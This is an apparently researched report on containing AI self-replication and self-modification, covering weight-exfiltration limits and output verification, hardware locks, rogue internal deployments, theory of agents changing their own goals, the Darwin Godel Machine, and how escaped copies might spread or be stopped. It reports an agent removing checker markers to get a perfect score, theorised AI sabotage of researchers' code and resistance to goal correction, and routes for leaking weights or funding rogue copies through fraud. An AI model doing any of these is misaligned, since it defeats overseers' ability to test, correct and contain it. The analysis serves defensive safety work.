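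Lampson's simplest rule, total isolation, forbids a confined program from calling any other program. Lampson thought this quite impractical, since even routine requests to the operating system can carry information. A milder set of rules allows calls to programs that are themselves trusted or confined, and lets the customer decide in advance what goes out through the remaining channels. One of these channels is the bill, since a program that sets its own price can encode information in the amount. Restricting the form of the bill reduces this leak to a few bits or tens of bits. Where closing a channel is impractical, Lampson suggested limiting its capacity. For an AI model's weights, a low enough limit is nearly as good as closing the channel, because the weights are so large. At 20 bits a bill, a 100-bit password could leak in five bills, but a 5-terabyte model would need two trillion.

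*Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011) answers Chalmers's objection by applying the confinement problem to superintelligence. It proposes a protocol that restricts how the AI may reply, and claims only that this might delay the damage. In *The AI containment problem*, a later summary for general readers, Yampolskiy calls long-term secure confinement unlikely and hopes to win researchers "a little more time".

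James Babcock, János Kramár and Yampolskiy then considered how to test artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental task a person can. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) starts from the problem that the tests may themselves be dangerous, because the AI might tamper with them, copy itself onto the internet or talk its operators into something rash. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2017) followed with guidelines for the software used to contain the AI. The problems they list include human factors and the trade-off between security and usability, which matters because researchers are tempted to bypass a container that slows their work too much.

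*Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021) reports that Yampolskiy and co-authors distinguish light containment, which is enough for limited systems, from heavy containment, which is meant to hold a superintelligence. They expect sensible researchers with limited money to settle for something in between. Turchin's own design is more elaborate, with more than 50 measures arranged like the safety systems of a nuclear power station. The AI's builders first design it to fail safely. They then watch for any attempt to improve itself or turn against them, isolate it from the outside world, and keep some means of stopping it if it gets out. Turchin thinks that anyone who has to rely on the isolation has probably failed already, and estimates that isolation has about a 10 per cent chance of stopping a malevolent AI.

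The argument for many layers is that they seldom all fail together. If 30 measures each fail independently with probability 0.9, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9^30, or about 4 per cent. But the failures would probably not be independent, since an AI clever enough to defeat one measure is more likely to defeat the next. Turchin accepts that the layers might hold an AI of about human ability but not a superintelligence, and that any container will fail eventually. He therefore recommends using the most capable systems only a limited number of times. If each use carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, a thousand uses would all go well about 90 per cent of the time, but a company that answers millions of requests a day could not keep to such a limit.

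### Isolating the machines that hold the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, defines five levels of security by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 most professional hackers looking for an easy target. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and dishonest employees, level 4 the routine operations of leading intelligence agencies, and level 5 the few operations that the most capable states give top priority. The levels draw on interviews with about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies.

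At level 5, the weights sit on a network with no outside connection, and even people allowed into the room can't take large amounts of data out. Copies that serve customers are an exception because they have to be reachable, so isolation suits training and research better than a public service. Isolation also fails if someone connects a cable wrongly or misconfigures a setting, as happened in Anthropic's hacking tests. RAND concluded that nobody could yet reach level 5 and that some of the necessary measures might take five years to develop.

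RAND also advises companies to keep the weights in a few monitored places, give fewer people access, and have those people use the model through an interface that doesn't let them read the weights. Some of the experts wanted to limit access to the low tens of people, while others thought that unworkable. The concern about leaks has some basis, since by RAND's count at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had already leaked permanently.

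RAND was writing about human thieves, but an AI agent with a programmer's job and permissions inside the company is in much the same position as a dishonest employee. Level 2 does not cover insiders. In *Security*, a talk on data centres published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading companies were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3, with perhaps a few starting level 4. If that is still about right, many companies have only recently begun to defend against the kind of attacker their own agents could become.

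Companies publish few details that would let outsiders check their security. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said it had more than 100 controls, including a requirement that two people approve access to model weights and early limits on outgoing data. It did not claim that these would stop the most sophisticated insiders. *Securing AI from exfiltration* mentions a task force that is trying to turn level 5, the highest security level, into a standard that companies can adopt.

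### Limiting how much data can leave

A limit on outgoing data works because a large model is so much bigger than its answers. Nolan reports that some leading models are thought to have upwards of 5 trillion weights, which is a press estimate and not a figure from the companies. At one byte per weight, a model of 5 trillion weights takes up 5 terabytes. Over a connection of 1 megabit (a million bits) per second, sending it would take

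5 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10^6 bits per second = 4 × 10^7 seconds

or about 463 days. The same connection can carry some 30,000 tokens of text a second, enough for about 600 people to receive answers at once.

A small model gets far less protection. One with 27 billion weights stored at 4 bits each takes up 13.5 gigabytes and would cross the same connection in 30 hours. Turchin suggests making an AI program deliberately large, but adds that it must be large compared with the internet connections and flash drives of its day, which keep improving. The file can also be compressed, so its original size overstates the protection. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026), which studies that problem, still counts strict upload limits among the most straightforward and effective defences.

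One megabit per second amounts to only 11 gigabytes a day, much less than a popular service needs. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues note in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) that hundreds of gigabytes often flow in and out of a provider's data centres each day. Someone who controlled a server could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers.

Their defence is to check the answers. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software then draws one using random-looking numbers computed from a starting value, the *seed*. A second machine with the same model and seed can repeat the draw and should nearly always get the same token. To hide data in an answer, the compromised server has to pick other tokens, which the second machine will detect. Even without tampering, the two machines sometimes pick different tokens because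 processors round numbers slightly differently, so a little data can still be hidden. In their best test, on a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, less than 0.5 per cent of the information in the answers remained usable for smuggling.

The table shows how long it would take to send each file out over a 1-megabit connection, and from a service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day, a figure from an example by Rinberg and colleagues. The unchecked column assumes that all of the service's traffic is stolen weights, and the last column assumes that 0.5 per cent is.

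| Model | File size | 1 megabit per second | 1,000 GB a day, unchecked | 1,000 GB a day, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 trillion weights, 1 byte each | 5 TB | 463 days | 5 days | 1,000 days |
| 122 billion weights, about 1 byte each | 119 GB | 11 days | 2.9 hours | 24 days |
| 27 billion weights, 4 bits each | 13.5 GB | 30 hours | 19 minutes | 2.7 days |

The delay is more useful if someone is watching for leaks. A security team has time to find and stop a leak that takes weeks, but not one that takes minutes. Rinberg and colleagues add that a model stolen over months or years may be obsolete by the time the copy is complete. That protects the owner's business more than it protects the public, because an obsolete model can still replicate. A limit must also apply to all of a company's servers together, because slow leaks from many servers add up to a fast one.

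Checking shows whether the server ran the model honestly, but Rinberg and colleagues say that it offers no defence if the model itself is meant to reveal the weights. Repeated checks also tend to raise a false alarm eventually. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) solves this with a test that can run after every answer indefinitely while keeping the chance of any false alarm below a chosen level. In trials on four models, the test quickly caught every attacker who did not know the seed, but within 250 answers it missed some who knew the seed and leaked only a few hundredths of a bit per token. The method protects weights much better than it protects passwords, because at 0.03 bits per token a 128-bit key would leak in about 4,300 tokens, while the 5-terabyte model would take more than a thousand trillion.

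RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about limits on output. Some thought them extremely useful and almost harmless to legitimate customers, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous. These figures give both sides some support, because a strict limit would do little harm on a research machine that a few hundred people use but would cripple a service with millions of customers.

None of this helps if the weights are public, because the new machine can download them itself once it has the web address. A 60-character address is 480 bits and crosses the 1-megabit connection in about half a millisecond. RAND sees no value in guarding particular copies of a model once its developer has released it, and according to *Securing AI from exfiltration* most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight. The size of the weights therefore protects only large closed models, whereas the models that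 have copied themselves in tests are open-weight.

### Tying weights to particular hardware

A developer can also try to make stolen weights unusable. The main technique is *confidential computing*, which keeps the weights encrypted except inside approved processors. To get the decryption key, a processor must send a key server a report of the software it is running, signed with a secret built into the chip. If the report matches an approved list, the server releases the key, and the processor decrypts the weights in a protected area that other software on the machine cannot read.

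RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, although the technology was not ready for everyday use in mid-2024. RAND also recommended developing devices that hold the weights and can only run the model, much as banks keep cryptographic keys in hardware that never releases them. Turchin considered a cruder version, an AI that runs on a unique computer, but any general-purpose computer can in principle imitate another, so a copy could still run elsewhere, only more slowly.

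Locked weights would be a strong barrier to replication on strangers' machines, even if the AI had persuaded an employee to carry the file out. But if anyone obtains a single decrypted copy, that copy and all copies made from it can run anywhere. The lock also doesn't stop an AI from starting extra copies on approved processors, and a developer who has already published a model's weights cannot lock them afterwards.

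### Checks by firms that rent out processors

Even an unlocked copy needs hardware to run on, and a model of 5 terabytes would need 63 H100 processors just to hold its weights. At the prices Air and colleagues reported, renting them would cost $160 to $250 an hour, or roughly $1.4 million to $2.2 million a year. A rental firm can reasonably ask a new customer placing an order that large who they are and what they are doing, and it can switch the machines off if the answers are unsatisfactory.

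Such questions are much less useful for small models. The 27-billion-weight model in the Palisade tests needed only one rented processor, as many students' and start-ups' jobs do. A model of that size, compressed to 13.5 gigabytes, would fit on a good gaming computer. Cloud companies could still verify every customer's identity, as banks do, and the US Department of Commerce proposed in January 2024 that they do so for foreign customers. But renting is the part of replication that models already do well, and the British AI Security Institute's tests include getting past an identity check with forged photographs. A human accomplice could also pass the check with a genuine passport.

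Rental checks also conflict with hardware locks. Confidential computing can keep a developer's weights secret from the owner of the data centre, but it would hide a replica just as well. The owner would still see who was paying, how many processors they were using and how much data was moving. To learn more, the owner could require customers to prove which software they were running, but many would object for good commercial reasons. Rental checks also don't apply to machines that the AI has broken into.

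### Copies that stay inside, and imitations

An AI could also run extra copies in its own developer's data centre, which is the "rogue deployment" that METR assessed at four companies. Limits on outgoing data would not prevent this because the copies never leave the data centre. The model's size would hardly matter either, since a link of 100 gigabits per second, which is not unusual between servers in a data centre, moves 5 terabytes in under seven minutes. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* suggests also limiting transfers between internal components, but a company that constantly trains and tests models cannot make those limits very tight.

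A better defence is to keep records of where the weights are and what the processors are doing. RAND recommends that companies track copies of weights across their own network from level 2 upwards. A company could also match every processor's work to an approved request, so that it can spot unexplained work. This matching becomes harder when AI agents submit and approve many of the requests. The company still has a great advantage over the owners of infected machines elsewhere, because it controls the power supply. It can shut down every copy in the building if someone notices them.

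A model can also be imitated without anyone moving its weights. In 2023, Stanford researchers trained a small Meta model on 52,000 examples generated with one of OpenAI's models, for under $600 in total. The resulting model, Alpaca, responded to instructions much as OpenAI's model did. The examples fit in a file of about 20 megabytes, which takes less than three minutes to send over a 1-megabit-per-second connection. RAND treats imitation as a separate threat, and its third security level limits how many answers one customer can collect.

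An imitation is in some ways a poor substitute for a copy. Early imitations picked up a large model's style more readily than its knowledge, and someone has to provide a model to start from and processors to train it. But more recently, the Chinese company DeepSeek made much smaller models considerably better at mathematics by training them on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from its large R1 model. An AI that produced such an imitation would not strictly have copied itself, and comparing the files would show no match. The imitation might still have enough of the AI's abilities to spread, and because it would be smaller, it could run in more places.

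The knowledge of how to build a good model is even harder to contain. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a sequel to RAND's work on weights, that weights can sit on a few guarded servers, while ideas exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, so a leaked idea can be very valuable. But the recipient still needs data and processors to train a model, and training a leading model takes a data centre.

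### Replicators that need something the outside world lacks

Biologists faced a version of this problem in the 1970s, when they learned to move genes from one organism to another. Bacteria copy themselves, and a committee of prominent scientists asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments until the hazards were better understood. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines that required closed laboratories and, for riskier work, bacteria that could hardly live anywhere else. One strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, known as χ1776, could not build its cell wall without a nutrient that is scarce in the human gut. The standard for such strains was that at most about one cell in 100 million should keep the transplanted DNA going outside special laboratory conditions.

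Engineers later borrowed the idea for molecular manufacturing, a still unrealised proposal to build products from individual molecules using tiny machines, some of which might copy themselves. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, describes two ways to make such a machine safe. In a *vitamin architecture*, the machine depends on a fuel or substance that does not occur in nature. In a *broadcast architecture*, it stores no instructions and acts only on instructions it receives by encrypted transmission. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a 2004 book by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, concludes that the broadcast design virtually removes the chance of replication outside a highly artificial setting.

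Both designs have close counterparts in AI. A program on a customer's computer that sends every request to a closed model follows the broadcast design, because it stops working if the company stops responding. The harness-only installations of the Toronto worm had the same weakness. Hardware-locked weights follow the vitamin design, with the decryption key as the vitamin.

A key or a decrypted file differs from a scarce nutrient because it is information, so one leak supplies it to everyone, whereas nobody can make the human gut rich in a nutrient by publishing something. The biologists could also grow billions of cells and count the survivors, so they could set a standard of one in 100 million. No comparable test exists for a lock whose attackers may include a clever AI. Large models do depend on fast processors, much as the cells depend on their nutrient, but the processors are on general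 sale, and smaller models need fewer of them every year.

According to Jacobstein, privately funded researchers kept submitting their experiments for review under the NIH rules although they did not have to, and the NIH was able to relax the rules over time. AI companies might hope to repeat this success. But those researchers had little to gain from a bacterium that could survive outside the lab, whereas people who download an open-weight model want it because it runs without its developer's permission.

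Molecular engineers also found that they could do without self-replication. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, argue that a factory of specialised parts could deliver the expected benefits, and Jacobstein describes any part removed from such a factory as "inert as a light bulb pulled from its socket". Similarly, an AI model seldom has to be able to copy itself to be useful, because developers can start as many copies as customers need. However, Freitas and Merkle warn that a safe version of a technology does not prevent anyone from building a dangerous one. They wanted governments to ban the most dangerous replicators and prepare defences against people who ignored the ban.

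## Can self-modification be limited in the same way?

A limit on copying protects a particular file, and comparing two files shows whether one is a copy of the other. Self-modification produces something new each time, so the same comparison shows only that something has changed, not whether the change is dangerous.

An exact copy, given the same harness and prompts, responds to any text with the same probabilities as the original, so tests of the original are evidence about every copy. The danger comes mostly from the number of copies. If a model does something harmful in one run out of 10,000, a thousand copies that each do ten jobs a day will do it about once a day. The copies also share every weakness, and they may meet situations the testers never tried.

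Test results for the original may not hold for a modified successor. Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals while leaving its abilities intact, so even a small change can invalidate earlier results. A more capable successor might also recognise a test that its predecessor did not. Someone therefore has to test each successor again, which takes longer than comparing files and can go wrong in more ways.

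### When would an agent change itself?

Theorists studied this question long before any AI could usefully edit its own code. They used idealised agents that always choose the action with the highest expected *utility*, a number that measures how well events satisfy the agent's goals. In *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (2011), Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring let such agents rewrite their own programs and asked whether they would harm themselves by doing so. The *Simpleton Gambit* entry on the discussion forum LessWrong explains their best-known example. The agent can get a larger reward than any other choice would bring, but only by turning itself into a program that repeats one default action. A utility-maximising agent accepts, and if it has misjudged the offer, it ends up with very little and can no longer do anything about it.

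A companion paper, Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, adds a "delusion box", which lets an agent replace the information reaching its sensors. An agent that seeks a reward signal will use the box to set the signal permanently to 1, the maximum. If it expects an average reward of r without the box, it will do this once it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 1/(2 − r), if not sooner. For r = 0.5, that threshold is two thirds. From then on, the main threat to its reward is that something might alter its code. Ring and Orseau argue that under simplified conditions it behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is survival. Making backup copies would be an obvious precaution for such an agent.

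Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, traced the problem to the way an agent evaluates its future. Let uₜ be the agent's utility function at step t, and hₖ everything that has happened up to a later step k. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant events count for less. What they call a *hedonistic* agent values an action at

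E[ Σ γ^(k−t) × uₖ₊₁(hₖ) ]

where E means the expected value and the sum runs over all steps from t onwards. A *realistic* agent values it at

E[ Σ γ^(k−t) × uₜ(hₖ) ]

The important difference is the subscript on u. The hedonistic agent scores each future step by the goals it will have at that step, while the realistic agent scores every future step by its current goals.

The paper's example is an AI that plays chess through a text interface, where a bug lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. The hedonistic agent maximizes its utility by making this change. Every future step then scores 1, for a total of 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ is 0.9, and the agent has no further reason to play well. The realistic agent predicts that its altered self would win fewer games, and because it currently values winning, it keeps its utility function.

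An *ignorant* agent also uses its present goals, but it predicts the future as if its actions could not change how it later chooses. It is indifferent to modifying itself and may do so by accident, like a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer.

Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent that starts out choosing optimally will modify itself only in ways that keep its later actions optimal by its original goals. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Bill Hibbard had reached a weaker result by assuming that an agent changes itself only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues think it would be hard to keep a highly intelligent agent from finding ways to modify itself, so they consider it more robust to build one that has no incentive to.

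That solution has a serious drawback. If the designers gave the agent the wrong goals and try to correct them, a realistic agent will resist, for the same reason that it does not change its goals itself. Read-only files avoid this, because the developer can still replace them. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do, and it allows the chess player to tamper with the program that reports who won.

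The theorem also gives the agent no reason to avoid copying itself. An exact copy has the same utility function, so a realistic agent would often see it as a useful helper. If advanced AI systems resemble this agent, they may be more willing to copy themselves than to change their goals. The resemblance is uncertain because today's language models have no explicit utility function.

A stricter design lets an AI change itself only after it has proved that the change is an improvement. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine*, proposed in 2003, may rewrite any part of its own program once it has proved that the rewrite increases its expected utility. *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studied a similar agent that must prove a modification is safe, and showed that, under certain assumptions about the outside world, the agent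 could justify minor changes that leave most of its design intact.

Such proofs are hard to find. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview by MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, Orseau estimated that searching for proofs turns a roughly exponential task into a double-exponential one. For a problem of size 5, this raises the number of steps from 2^5, or 32, to 2^32, or about 4 billion. AI has become much better at proving theorems since then, but a proof of improvement also needs an accurate model of the world in which the new version will run.

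### Would an AI fear its successor?

Many arguments about AI risk assume that an AI able to improve itself would do so, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, objects that these arguments also give an AI reason not to improve itself. If people have reason to fear a more capable system whose goals they cannot verify, so does a less capable AI. Salib adds that "fear" here can be a metaphor for how the AI would act.

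An AI that is rewarded in training for making paper clips, and makes them by bending metal, may come to value bending metal for its own sake. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, and it has happened in a simpler setting. One AI learned to open chests in a virtual world where keys were scarcer than chests. When researchers moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it could not use.

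Suppose the paper-clip AI trains a successor with the same reward. The successor discovers that casting clips is faster than bending them, and learns to value casting. By the first AI's standards this is a disaster, even though more paper clips are made. The first AI could copy the reward function, but it could not reliably pass on the goals it had learned, because nobody knows how to read them out of the weights.

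The AI's behaviour then depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk, and *aligning* a successor, which means giving it the intended goals. Salib thinks recognising the risk is the easiest and alignment the hardest. An AI able to improve itself would therefore already recognise the risk but not yet know how to align a successor, so it would hold off on improving itself. Salib predicted that progress would level off for a time at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

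Salib also considers an AI that makes millions of exact copies of itself instead of training a successor. The copies would have identical goals, so perhaps they could all work towards the same ends. Salib doubts this, partly because large groups often behave in ways that their members did not intend. More importantly, the goal might refer to the AI itself. If the AI aims to maximise the metal that *it* bends, a copy with the same kind of goal would compete with it for metal. Salib expects such goals to be common, because training usually rewards an AI for its own actions rather than those of others.

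This objection to copying seems weak for current agents, whose immediate goals come largely from their prompts. The copies that Air and colleagues chained across four countries all had the same instructions and nothing to compete for. Any copy can satisfy an instruction to finish a piece of work. Salib's argument is much stronger against retraining than against copying, so an AI that took it seriously might respond by making copies.

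The argument also does not apply to some kinds of improvement. An AI can get a better harness or a faster processor without changing its weights, and it can keep the old version in case the new one is worse. Salib accepts that better hardware is a relatively low-risk way for an AI to improve itself, though running much faster might still change its priorities. The minor changes that Fallenstein and Soares consider are a similar exception. Moreover, an AI that expects its developer to replace it even if it does not improve itself might prefer a successor that it had helped to shape.

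The most practical difficulty is that developers decide whether to improve AI. Salib concedes that people could push AI past human ability without any self-improving AI. Since 2024, models have become much more capable, and they routinely help with the work when asked. This does not refute a prediction about what AIs would do if the choice were theirs, but the predicted reluctance has provided little protection so far. Such reluctance would also have drawbacks. Salib suggests that AIs might corrupt researchers' data or put bugs in their code to prevent a successor, and developers would have no easy way to tell sabotage with a good result from other sabotage.

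### How AI systems modify themselves now

The simplest form of self-modification is an agent editing its own harness. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, is an early case that replaces Schmidhuber's proofs with tests. The system starts with one coding agent built on a fixed language model. In each round it selects an agent from an archive, has that agent modify its own code, and tests the new version on programming problems. Versions that still work go into the archive, including some that score worse than their parents, because a poor version can lead to a good one later.

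Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Among other changes, the agents gave themselves better tools for editing files. The model's weights stayed the same, so making them read-only would not have prevented this improvement.

The experiment also showed why an agent should not be able to edit the test. Zhang and colleagues tried to train out an agent's habit of claiming to have run tools when it had not. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the checking software used. The agents could not change the procedure that selected parents and maintained the archive, but later designs give up some of that separation. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the systems Hyperagents and Gödel Agent make the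 modification procedure itself editable. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools during a task, leaving no natural pause to test the new version.

An agent can also change its later behaviour without editing any code, by saving notes. The notes that small models left for their copies in Zhou and Freeman's device study worked this way. The model reads a saved note as more text, and the note can change what the agent does as much as a new instruction can.

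Further training changes a model's weights, but this does not normally happen while the model answers requests, because training is a separate job that needs data, processors and permission to write a new file. An agent with all three could retrain itself, or train another model, as Anthropic's automated safety researchers do under human direction.

The most consequential form of self-modification is helping to build the next model. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude writes 80 per cent of the company's new code, and that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the second figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It also repeatedly tests how much Claude can speed up the code that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 managed about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview managed about 52-fold in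 April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup.

Claude agents also ran a research project on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The project measured how much of the gap a method closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and the scoring.

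People are still better at choosing what to work on. Anthropic asked models for a better next step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unproductive path. A judge (another copy of Claude) rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. When the researcher's choice had been good, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20 per cent of the time.

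Anthropic writes that it has not reached full recursive self-improvement and that reaching it is not inevitable. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 per cent.

### Which changes can a developer block?

Blocking direct changes to the weights is about as easy as any limit on copying. The machines that run a model only need to read its weights file, so the operating system can block all writes to it. The company can also compute a short fingerprint of the approved file and refuse to load any file whose fingerprint differs. An agent might still make an altered copy elsewhere, but it would need a machine that would run it.

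The same methods work for a harness. A developer can keep its code outside the agent's reach and restore a clean version before every job. Deleting all notes at the end of a job is equally simple but more disruptive, because an agent that works on a project for weeks has to remember what it did. The developer could have people read the notes before the agent uses them again, though a harmless-looking note can affect a model in ways those people do not foresee.

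A company can require approval before further training starts. Large training runs occupy many processors for a long time, so an unapproved one is hard to hide from whoever keeps the accounts. Small ones are easier to hide, particularly in a company that runs thousands of experiments. The person who approves a run may also know what the data is for without knowing how it will change the model's behaviour.

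None of these measures applies when a model helps build its successor, because that help consists of ordinary code, data and experimental results that the company asked for. To block it completely, the company would have to stop using AI in AI development. It could instead forbid AI systems from working on certain parts, such as the tests used to decide whether a successor is safe. This restriction is sensible, but a successor's behaviour depends on everything that went into its training, and AI systems could still work on most of that.

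Human review is the obvious safeguard, but Anthropic reports that it has become a bottleneck as the volume of code has grown. If the same people had to read eight times as much code in the same hours, each line would get an eighth of the attention. The company therefore also has Claude review proposed changes. In a retrospective check, this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Those bugs were accidental, and Claude might be worse at catching a deliberate flaw in code written by the same model, since whatever led one copy to insert the flaw could lead another to let it pass.

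Anthropic warns that the rare misalignment in today's models could also compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less well understood. If each new model had a 2 per cent chance of a serious fault that testing missed, the chance of at least one such fault in ten generations would be about 18 per cent. The real rate is unknown, and it might rise if a faulty model helped to design the next round of tests.

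Clark told Axios that organisations, and eventually societies, need tools to check that these systems' work matches human intentions. Anthropic says it would probably slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but notes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. None of these measures works on open-weight models, which anyone can retrain.

### Starting with systems that can do neither

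In *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2014), Steve Omohundro proposed starting with heavily restricted AI systems and loosening the restrictions gradually. He compared this to building a stone arch, which needs a wooden frame until it can stand by itself. The first systems would run only on specified hardware, with specified resources, and could neither improve nor copy themselves. People would use them to help design and verify somewhat less restricted systems, and would remove restrictions only when they could show that doing so was safe.

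This plan is attractive because its early stages do not depend on getting an AI's goals right. If a restricted system turns out to have bad goals, its owner can switch it off, since there is only one version and it runs on known machines. But the later stages depend on proofs that nobody can yet give for large neural networks, and a system too limited to be dangerous may also be unable to help verify its successor.

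Developers have partly followed the plan for copying, because closed models ordinarily cannot access their own weights. They have followed it much less for improvement. Anthropic does not bar the models that write most of its code from improving AI, and it has strong commercial reasons to give them more of that work. A developer could still adopt a weaker version of Omohundro's rule, under which an AI may contribute to its successor but may not start a training run, alter the safety tests or approve the result.

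## Could escaped copies be stopped?

Any barrier to copying can fail, so the appeal of containment depends partly on whether people could stop copies that escaped. Stopping them might mean ending their growth, keeping their numbers low or removing every copy. Defenders have often achieved the first two against ordinary computer worms, but they have seldom removed every copy.

### When copies multiply and when they die out

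Suppose each copy starts new copies at an average rate of *b* per day, and defenders remove copies at a rate of *r* per day. The number of copies, N, then changes according to

dN/dt = (b − r) × N

The number of copies grows exponentially if *b* is larger than *r* and shrinks exponentially if *r* is larger. On average, a copy lasts 1/*r* days and so leaves *b*/*r* successors. Epidemiologists call the same ratio the reproduction number of a disease, and an outbreak grows only while that number is above one.

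If copies double every three days when nobody removes any, which fits Zhou and Freeman's estimate for household devices, *b* is (ln 2)/3, or about 0.23. One infected device becomes about a million in 60 days, or twenty doublings. To halt growth, defenders must remove about 23 per cent of infected devices every day, so the average device can stay infected for only 4.3 days. That means removing 23 devices a day when a hundred are infected and about 230,000 a day when a million are.

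A weaker effort that removed 10 per cent of copies a day would delay the millionth infection from day 60 to about day 105. Removing 30 per cent a day would halve the number of copies every ten days, but even then a million copies would take about 200 days to fall to one.

Growth also slows as the replicator runs out of targets. If copies spend most of their time searching at random for a device they can enter, *b* falls in proportion to the number of such devices. Patching 60 per cent of them would cut *b* from 0.23 to about 0.09, so removing 10 per cent of the copies a day would then be enough to end the outbreak. Patching would help less at first if the replicator ran on very slow devices, because it would spend most of its time on installation.

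### What ended earlier worms

| Worm | How it got in | What slowed or ended it | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris, 1988 | Flaws in Unix network programs, and weak passwords | Researchers took it apart and published fixes within days; some sites disconnected | Almost nothing |
| Conficker, 2008 | Mainly a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched a month earlier | Patching, and a coalition that blocked the web addresses it used to fetch instructions | About a million infected machines six years later |
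| Mirai, 2016 | Some 60 factory-set usernames and passwords on cameras, routers and similar devices | Better passwords, blocking by network operators, and the prosecution of its authors | Many descendants, because the authors had published its code |
| WannaCry, 2017 | A Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier | A researcher registered a web address that acted as an off switch; patching | A variant that stopped production at the chip maker TSMC in 2018 |

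The Morris worm ended quickly because the internet of 1988 had only about 60,000 machines, and many of their administrators knew one another. *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical*, a commentary from the consultancy Forrester, credits the worm with helping to show that the internet needed security norms and laws. Later worms spread among far more machines, whose owners often never learned of the infection. Mirai doubled about every 75 minutes at first. If escaped AI copies doubled every three days, defenders would have much longer to react, provided they noticed the early copies.

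Conficker is the most discouraging case for anyone hoping to remove every copy. Each day the worm generated a list of web addresses where it might find new instructions. The coalition worked out the lists in advance and registered or blocked the addresses. This kept the worm's makers from using the infected machines but did not remove the worm from them. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten found in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015) that national clean-up centres had no visible effect on how quickly infections disappeared.

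Most of these remedies relied on something the worm could not change. The same patch blocked WannaCry's way into every machine, and its off switch worked because every copy checked the same address. An AI worm could look for another way in. Guan and colleagues' worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts against newly published weaknesses. They warn that such a worm could act on a security notice within days, before many organisations had installed the patch. It could also alter its own code after entering a machine, making it harder for antivirus software to recognise.

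Patching would still help, because each patch removes one way in and the worm was far from certain to find another. Across the test, 44 per cent of its attempts to take control of a machine succeeded. However, many machines that withstood one copy fell to another, because each copy worked through the problem from scratch. If attempts are independent and each has a 44 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of four succeeds is about 90 per cent. Limiting repeated attempts could therefore matter as much as making each attempt harder.

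Disconnecting a machine or erasing its disk works no matter how the worm got in, but the machine may be reinfected if its weakness isn't fixed. The Mirai malware ran only in memory, so a restart cleared it, but a device that still had its factory password could be reinfected within minutes. After an attack by an AI worm, the owner might not know which weakness to fix.

Surviving copies of an AI would also matter more than those of an ordinary worm. Conficker's remaining copies have done little since its makers lost the means to send them instructions, but a surviving AI with its own weights could plan a new attack without anyone's help. However, its weights would not improve by themselves, so an old copy would face steadily better defences unless it found a newer model to run.

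### Copies that pay for their own computers

An AI might avoid much of this by renting or buying its machines. Clymer, Wijk and Barnes at METR considered that route in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), for agents of roughly human ability. Their main example of income was business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals pose as, say, a supplier and persuade an employee to send money. They estimated that rogue agents with 5 per cent of that market could make hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

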